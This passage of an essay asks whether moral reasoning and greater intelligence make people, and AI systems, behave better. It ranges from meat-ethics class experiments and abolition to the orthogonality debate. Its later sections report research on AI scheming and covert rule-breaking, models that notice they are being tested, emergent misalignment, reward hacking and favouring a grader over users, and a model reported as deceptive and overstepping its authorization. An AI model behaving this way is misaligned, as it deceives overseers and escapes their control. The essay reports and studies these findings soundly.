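An experiment avoids that problem. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Singer divided students in four large philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside into two groups. One group read James Rachels' argument that the pleasure of eating meat doesn't justify the suffering of factory-farmed animals. The other read an article by Singer about giving to charity. Each group then discussed its article for 50 minutes and could watch a short campaign video at home. Singer and Cokelet predicted that the class on meat would change what students bought, while Schwitzgebel, with the ethics professors in mind, predicted no detectable effect.

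The researchers obtained 13,642 campus food receipts for 495 of the students. They focused on purchases of at least $4.99, to leave out most snacks and drinks. Among students who had discussed meat, the share of these purchases containing meat fell from 52% to 45%, while in the charity group it stayed at 52%. The difference lasted at least several weeks. It came from many students eating a little less meat, and judging by the receipts, only one student probably became vegetarian.

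It is less clear that the *argument* caused this. In a questionnaire, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group, but students' opinions were only weakly related to what they bought. The teachers who led the meat discussions were all vegetarians and might have influenced students by example. Assignment to the groups was also only partly random. Students who read Singer's own article, by contrast, were slightly less inclined than the others to say that they would avoid spending heavily on luxuries.

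In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023) repeated the experiment with mostly non-vegetarian teachers. They had receipts for only 113 of the students who took the class, and compared them with 226 students who didn't. Meat fell from 51% to 42% of the larger purchases among students who took the class and hardly changed among those who didn't. Students of non-vegetarian teachers cut back about as much as students of vegetarian ones, so the effect didn't require a vegetarian teacher's example.

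This time half the students watched factory-farm footage in class and the other half only read and talked. Opinions shifted about equally in both groups, but purchases changed more among those who saw the film. Meat fell from 51% to 37% of their larger purchases, compared with 50% to 47% for the other group, a drop that could easily be chance. With small purchases included, meat's share in the group without the film fell from 30% to 25%, which was barely statistically significant. So there is good evidence that a class including film can change what students eat, but rather thin evidence that reading and discussion alone can.

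Studies of other audiences give little reason to expect large effects. Hankins, Balhatchet and colleagues (2025) showed videos to 102 Cambridge students and then offered them a free formal dinner (*Educational Presentations Reduce Meat Consumption Across Two Universities*). About 20% of those who watched a video on the ethics or environmental impact of animal farming chose the plant-based meal, compared with none of the 20 students in the control group. The ethics video alone had no statistically clear effect, the researchers did not assign colleges at random, and the videos' maker paid for the study. Across 41 randomized studies that measured what people actually ate, Seth Ariel Green, Maya Mathur and colleagues found an average effect of 0.07 standard deviations (*Meaningfully reducing meat consumption is an unsolved problem*). The fall from 52% to 45% at Riverside is roughly 0.14 standard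 deviations, twice as large but still small.

Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggested that people mostly behave as their peers do, which could explain why one class affects students when a whole career seems not to affect professors. A class can change students' idea of what their peers find normal, while an ethicist keeps the same colleagues. Professors may also have already made any changes when they were students themselves.

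The classroom and survey results on meat may hardly differ, though. Ethicists were eight percentage points less likely than professors outside philosophy to have eaten meat at dinner, about the same as the classroom effect, but the survey was too small to distinguish that gap from chance. Philosophers outside ethics ate no more meat than the ethicists, but many of them had probably encountered the same arguments. Most of the other comparisons involved duties that everyone already accepts, such as answering students' emails, and it is unclear what a further argument could add. Both sets of studies are consistent with moral arguments changing people's opinions a good deal and their conduct a little.

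### Who ended the slave trade?

Small effects on individuals could still add up if a few of those individuals go on to organize others. Thomas Clarkson did this after stepping onto Singer's escalator without knowing where it went. In 1785, as a student at Cambridge, he entered a Latin essay competition on whether it is lawful to enslave people against their will. He wanted the prize, and he won it. Riding to London afterwards, he couldn't stop thinking that if what he had written was true, somebody ought to put an end to slavery. He got off his horse and sat down by the road in distress. Two years later he helped to found the committee that led the British campaign against the slave trade.

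Arguments had already moved some people who had much more to lose. John Woolman, an American Quaker, spent years reasoning with Quaker slave owners in their homes. In 1776 the Quakers' Philadelphia meeting barred its members from owning slaves. Britain also acted against its economic interest. The historian Seymour Drescher showed that the slave trade was still profitable when Parliament banned it in 1807, and Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape (1999) estimated that suppressing it cost Britain nearly 2% of its national income a year for sixty years.

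The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson doubts that arguments alone could have brought about abolition. In *Social Movements, Experiments in Living, and Moral Progress* (2014), she argues that power biases moral reasoning. People who benefit from an institution easily mistake their interests for what is right, and they can ignore the objections of those they dominate. Good arguments against slavery had existed for a long time, and slaveholders had answers to all of them. Large numbers of people eventually made the arguments impossible to ignore. In 1792 about 390,000 people signed petitions to Parliament against the slave trade. At the end of 1831 tens of thousands of enslaved people in Jamaica rose in revolt, and Parliament voted to abolish slavery in most of the empire less than two years after the fighting ended. It compensated the owners but not the people they had enslaved.

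Anderson's account corrects Singer's more than it contradicts it. The woman in the quarrel over nuts had to give reasons because she needed the band's support, whereas a planter in Jamaica did not need the agreement of the people he enslaved. Petitions, boycotts and revolts forced slaveholders to justify themselves too, because the people opposing them could now make trouble. But most of the petitioners were not enslaved and had little to gain, so something had to persuade them first, and the obvious candidates are the campaign's arguments and testimony.

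William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), argues that abolition was not inevitable. Many societies had slavery, but organized campaigns to abolish it altogether appeared only in the eighteenth century, and began with a few Quakers. The Dutch were rich, commercial and literate, yet they produced no comparable popular movement and kept slavery in their Caribbean colonies until 1863. This counts against Pinker's suggestion that rational people were bound to reject slavery. The evidence isn't conclusive, because revolutionary France abolished slavery by a different route in 1794, after a huge slave revolt in what is now Haiti, though Napoleon restored it eight years later.

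### Beings who dropped out of the circle

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen questions whether the circle of moral concern has expanded at all. According to the summary *The Narrowing Circle (Gwern)*, he thinks believers in moral progress count the groups that have gained concern and overlook those that have lost it. Modern societies have mostly stopped making sacrifices to gods, protecting sacred animals, tending ancestors' graves and respecting the wishes of the dead. They also hold tens of thousands of prisoners in solitary confinement and raise animals on an industrial scale.

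The best reply is that a change in beliefs is different from a loss of concern. An atheist neglects the gods because he thinks they don't exist, not because he has decided that their interests don't matter. Singer meant his circle to include only beings that can feel, which also leaves out the dead. But by the same reasoning, the end of the witch trials can't count as an expansion of the circle, since Europeans stopped executing witches largely because they stopped believing in witchcraft.

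It also doesn't deal with prisoners or farm animals, which certainly exist and feel pain. The summary suggests that our ancestors would have built factory farms if they had known how, so the farms may reflect more power over animals rather than less sympathy for them. That is plausible, since our ancestors enjoyed bear-baiting. A commenter on the summary distinguishes who can count morally from how much they actually count. Animals have gained on the first measure, with laws against cruelty and a large philosophical literature, but people now raise far more of them in confinement. Among both professors and whole societies, opinion seems to have changed more than behaviour.

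### Himmler at Poznań

Reasoning can also work against sympathy. In his review for The New Atlantis, Randal Hendrickson cites Heinrich Himmler's speech to SS officers at Poznań in October 1943. Himmler acknowledged that it was hard to stand among hundreds of corpses, praised his men for enduring it and remaining "decent", and argued that killing the Jews was a duty to the German people. The empathy that Pinker distrusted was the obstacle to murder in this case, and Himmler gave his men reasons to set it aside. In a 1974 essay that discussed Himmler, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett concluded that people should sometimes let sympathy overrule their principles.

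Part of Himmler's case was bad reasoning. He falsely claimed that the Jews had wanted to destroy Germany, and he protected the claim from correction. He complained that every German knew one decent Jew and wanted an exception made for him. His listeners' experience contradicted the theory, but he treated that experience as weakness. He also told his listeners never to speak of the killing in public, which kept his reasons from anyone who might have challenged them.

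But Himmler also had a moral premise. He said that an SS man owed honesty and decency only to people of his own blood. If ten thousand Russian women collapsed while digging an anti-tank ditch, he cared only whether the ditch got finished. That indifference doesn't depend on any false belief about a conspiracy. Correcting his facts would have destroyed his stated case for murdering the Jews, but his premise would still have allowed him to work the Russians to death. The premise is the same bare appeal to "ours" that the band makes, and if he would accept another people treating his own this way, he contradicts himself no more than King Henry does. Calling the premise a failure of reasoning requires agreeing with Singer's later view that the equal importance of other people's interests is a truth that reason can grasp.

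## Would a more intelligent AI be more moral?

If people can grasp through reasoning that everyone's interests matter equally, a mind that reasons much better than ours should be able to grasp it too. In *The Most Good You Can Do*, Singer (2015) applied this idea to superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. He argued that if beings with highly developed powers of reasoning are better able to take an impartial stance, there is some reason to think that superintelligent beings will do the most good they can, "even without any special effort on our part".

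The argument that a more intelligent AI would be more moral needs three premises. Greater intelligence must include better reasoning about what to aim for, not only about how to achieve it. That reasoning must lead to impartiality, and the AI must then act impartially. The case of King Henry casts doubt on the second premise, and the ethics professors' dinners cast doubt on the third. AI raises a doubt about the first, because intelligence may not have to involve reasoning about ends at all.

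### Bostrom's orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised that doubt in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis is that, in principle, an agent could have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean instrumental rationality, or skill at predicting, planning and choosing means to an end. An AI could be extremely skilled in this sense and want only to count grains of sand. An AI that wanted only to make paperclips might turn everything into paperclips, including us, without bearing anyone ill will.

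Bostrom's thesis depends heavily on this definition of intelligence. He remarked that the thesis might hold even if there are moral facts and fully understanding them would motivate anyone. Derek Parfit had imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday, so that he would choose agony next Tuesday over a twinge on Wednesday. Parfit thought this plainly irrational. Bostrom replied that the man could still be superb at planning, and therefore highly intelligent, while lacking some sensitivity to reasons that full rationality requires. A superintelligence could lack this sensitivity too. Bostrom's view of intelligence is therefore compatible with Singer's view of moral truth.

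The orthogonality thesis is also about which minds are possible, so it rules out a guarantee that an intelligent AI will behave well, but Singer's conditional is about which minds are likely. A few novels have been written without the letter *e*, but a reader who picks up a novel at random shouldn't expect one. The philosopher Peter Railton suggested in 2020 that learning to respond to morally relevant features of a situation may be closely tied to learning to respond to relevant features of any kind. If so, engineers could not easily remove an AI's moral sensitivity without damaging its general ability to solve problems. Most highly intelligent AIs might then be morally sensitive, even though a brilliant paperclip maximizer remained possible.

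### Could it think of something better than winning?

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2021) argued that the usual case for AI risk changes the meaning of "intelligence" halfway through. The case combines the orthogonality thesis with the claim that a superintelligent AI would escape human control. A chess program has instrumental intelligence, but it only searches for good moves and isn't dangerous. To become dangerous, it would have to consider facts outside the game, such as that it can't win if somebody turns it off. That takes general intelligence of the human kind, and humans can also question their goals, as an adult playing chess with a small child does when deciding that it would be better to lose.

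Müller and Cannon imagined a superintelligent Go player that could think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or of killing everyone to improve its chances. They asked why it couldn't also think that some things matter more than winning at Go.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) replied, in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, that an AI could certainly consider changing its goal. Suppose a paperclip maximizer wonders whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and its standard is still the number of paperclips. It will almost always keep its present goal, because doing so produces more of them. Häggström allowed for odd exceptions. A more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximizer takes up conservation, and offer it a huge number of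 paperclips if it agrees. The maximizer would then change its goal because the change would lead to more paperclips.

The philosopher Leonard Dung made a similar reply in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024). A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and still have no instrumental reason to revise its final goal because of them. Under the orthogonality thesis, an agent's intelligence doesn't determine its goals. Moral reasoning is an ability, so a machine can have any amount of it without caring about morality.

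Humans do seem to revise their deepest goals, and neither reply explains this very well. Häggström suggested that we change our aims because we don't clearly know what they are. Dung suggested that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as the drive to eat, which we never give up. Hunger strikers are a difficult case for that suggestion, because they refuse food for the sake of another goal. Dung's other answer, that goals may form differently in humans and machines, is more plausible, but it means we can't settle the matter by thinking about intelligence in general.

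Häggström admitted that his argument was somewhat circular, because it assumes that the AI has a fixed final goal to consult. He said that Müller and Cannon's hope could be fulfilled only if there were an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover it, and discovering it would compel the agent to obey it. He was sceptical of this combination, which he called the "Moral Realism Tall Order", but did not rule it out.

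In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41% favoured internalism, the view that a sincere moral judgment necessarily brings some motivation with it. Together these views seem to imply that an AI which knew the moral truth would be motivated to follow it. Dung thinks this misreads internalism, which is a view about what counts as a moral judgment. Suppose an AI says that killing is wrong and then turns everybody into paperclips. An internalist can accept that this might happen and deny that the AI was making a sincere moral judgment, which Dung says is "not comforting".

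A better argument for the optimists starts from how an AI would get its goals. In *Superintelligence as superethical*, the philosopher Steve Petersen (2016) pointed out that even "maximize paperclips" is too vague to program. Programmers couldn't decide every case in advance, such as whether to count staples, clips only 20 nanometres long, or clips too flimsy to use, so the AI would have to work out what its final goal was. Petersen thought it would look for the interpretation that fitted best with its other aims and beliefs, much as people do when they try to decide what they really want. Ethics could then enter into its reasoning about goals.

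This is a difficulty for Häggström's picture, in which the maximizer already knows exactly what it is maximizing. But coherent goals need not be kind. Petersen himself mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering in the world as possible. The outcome of this sort of reasoning depends a great deal on its starting point, which for an AI comes largely from training.

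Current training methods give some support to the orthogonality thesis. In reinforcement learning, developers can reward a system for almost any result, and the system gets better at earning the reward. In one boat-racing game, an AI learned to circle endlessly, hitting targets for points, and never finished the race. Dung leaves open whether developers could produce abilities as broad as a superintelligence's whichever reward they chose. If some goals are much better than others for learning about the world, intelligence and goals might be less independent than the game suggests.

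### Chickens, psychopaths and hungry aliens

In 2025 the economist Scott Sumner argued that humans have become more ethical over history as they have become more intelligent, which gives some reason to expect the same of machines. He even thought that an AI outside its makers' control might behave better than an obedient one. If Nazis built an AI, people would have more to fear if it shared Nazi values than if it didn't. That is a good reason not to equate obedience with morality, but it doesn't establish that the disobedient AI would be good.

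Historically, people have learned to cooperate in larger and larger groups, which usually benefits them. They have also become kinder to some beings who have nothing to offer in return, but much less reliably. Most people now know roughly how farmed chickens live, and they mostly go on buying the cheapest chicken. Becoming rich enough to afford to treat animals better seems to change people's behavior more than becoming clever enough to see why they should. A superintelligence might treat fairly other AIs that could help or harm it, and have no such reason to treat us well. More hopefully, it might have so many resources that sparing humans would use almost none of them, though it would still have to care about us a little.

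Psychopaths offer a test of whether understanding others leads to caring about them. Railton cited their cognitive deficits as evidence that moral and general learning are connected. However, Harma Meffert and colleagues (2013) scanned the brains of 18 psychopathic offenders as they watched films of hands caressing or hurting each other. The offenders' brains responded less than other people's did, but the difference shrank considerably when the researchers asked the offenders to empathize. They seem to have had much of the ability to empathize but not to have used it habitually.

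Singer has acknowledged that a rational being might not act on the moral truth. In an interview for the Future of Life Institute's *On Becoming a Moral Realist with Peter Singer* (2018), he predicted that aliens clever enough to reach us would be able to see that our interests deserve the same weight as similar interests of their own, but that some might eat us anyway because they loved the taste. He explained that they, like us, might not be purely rational. So he treats the motivation gap as a failure of rationality, but one that even a being intelligent enough for interstellar travel could have.

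An AI without the failing might not be safe for us either. Singer wrote in 2015 that replacing our species with another form of conscious intelligent life would not in itself be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. He cared whether the AI would promote the wellbeing of all sentient beings, including itself. Bostrom had already reasoned similarly in *Superintelligence* (2014) that if pleasure is the only good, a perfectly moral AI should rearrange all available matter, including human bodies, into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram. As a compromise, he suggested that we keep the Milky Way and give up the other hundred billion or so galaxies.

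An impartial AI would at least count our suffering and deaths as bad, so it wouldn't kill us just to make paperclips, but it might kill us to replace us with happier beings. Anyone who hopes that intelligence will make AI moral, and therefore safe, also has to assume that the correct morality is compatible with our survival.

### Pinker and the shmoos

Pinker thinks better reasoning has helped make humans more moral, but he treats an AI's intelligence and its motives as separate. In *We're told to fear robots* (Popular Science, 2018), an extract from *Enlightenment Now*, he accuses people who fear an AI takeover of confusing intelligence with motivation. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something", he writes. He argues that humans want to dominate their rivals because they are products of natural selection. An AI that people designed could just as easily resemble the shmoos, comic-strip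 creatures that use their considerable ingenuity to barbecue themselves for humans to eat.

This is very close to the orthogonality thesis, though Pinker uses the idea to reassure people and Bostrom used it to worry them. If goals are separate from intelligence, an AI has no built-in wish to conquer us or to spare us, so the idea can't reassure anyone by itself. An AI might also seek power without any desire to dominate, because power is useful for almost any goal.

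Pinker also argues that the paperclip story requires an AI brilliant enough to rearrange matter but too stupid to understand an instruction. In his view, intelligence includes interpreting what people mean and choosing the action that best satisfies conflicting goals. This is a fair point against stories in which the AI misunderstands us. It doesn't apply to an AI that knows exactly what we meant but has different goals, since intelligence would help it balance only the goals it has.

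I think this is consistent with the moral Flynn effect, because Pinker's argument that reason favours peace assumed reasoners who could affect one another's welfare. A superintelligence that we could neither help nor hurt would not meet that condition, so the moral Flynn effect, even if real, gives us little reason to expect kindness from it. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, accepts that AI's dangers are real but suggests that "doomerism" may be counterproductive. His case for calm has to rest, as it did in 2018, on engineers testing and correcting their systems.

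### How do more capable models behave?

Today's models are not superintelligent, but they differ widely in ability, and the more capable ones are often better at moral judgment. Muhammad Shahrul Zaim bin Ahmad and Kazuhiro Takemoto (2025) gave 52 language models dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save. Among models with openly available weights, the larger ones tended to give answers closer to those of humans, although newer versions of a model were not consistently closer than older ones. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026), the psychologists Simon Myers and Jim Everett accept that more capable models on the market tend to agree better with human moral intuitions, but they attribute this largely to expensive safety training, not to intelligence itself.

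A model's agreement with people about imaginary cars is somewhat like a person's answers to the questionnaire about meat. We can't infer from it what the model will do when it has a task to finish and a chance to cheat.

Experiments suggest that training can greatly change how a model behaves without making it much more or less intelligent. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Bronson Schoen and colleagues (2025) taught OpenAI's o3 model to reason about a set of principles against deception before it acted. In their tests, the rate at which it secretly broke rules or hid information fell from 13% to 0.4%, though part of the improvement may have come from the model noticing more often that it was being tested. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) made a model behave worse by training GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with undisclosed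 security flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the retrained model gave malicious or alarming answers about 20% of the time, including that AIs should enslave humans, while the original model gave none.

Training that makes a model more capable can also make its conduct worse. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) studied versions of o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then tested which it did. Later versions were more likely to do what the grader wanted. Becoming more impartial would give a model no obvious reason to favour its grader.

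In September 2026 Reuters reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorization. One model doesn't establish a trend, but companies can't assume that the next model will behave better because it is more intelligent.

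This evidence does not cleanly test Singer's conditional. Companies work hardest on the behaviour of their best models, so good conduct in those models is weak evidence that intelligence improves morals. The o3 results have the opposite problem, because the later versions had more practice at pleasing a grader, which may have taught them to favour pleasing it. A fairer test would compare models of different ability that nobody had trained to be good or bad. Even that would be difficult, since language models learn from human writing, which is full of moral opinions. But if intelligence reliably produced good conduct, companies would presumably not need to work so hard to get it.

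### What people expect of a clever machine

Many people seem to believe Singer's conditional without having heard the argument for it. Myers and Everett ran nine studies with 3,895 participants, and in each, people expected a more intelligent AI to be more moral. In a typical study, some participants read about an AI called OmegaAI and others about a man called Tom. Both started with very low intelligence and became superhumanly intelligent after a breakthrough, which for Tom was a pill.

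The most revealing studies separated moral competence, such as knowing moral norms and predicting harm, from moral motivation, such as wanting to help and to be fair. Participants expected a more intelligent machine to be more morally competent, which is reasonable, but they also expected it to be better motivated. In one study with 362 people, the breakthrough raised ratings of OmegaAI's moral motivation by about one standard deviation, roughly twice the increase for Tom. It also increased participants' trust in OmegaAI but not in Tom.

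Myers and Everett asked another 365 people directly what the breakthrough would change. These participants expected it to make both Tom and OmegaAI more trustworthy and more dangerous, so they weren't simply naive about the risks. Although the researchers had told them to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve a goal, whatever the goal was, they still expected the more intelligent machine to care more about helping others. The participants were British and were rating an imaginary machine, so their answers may not predict how people treat a real one.
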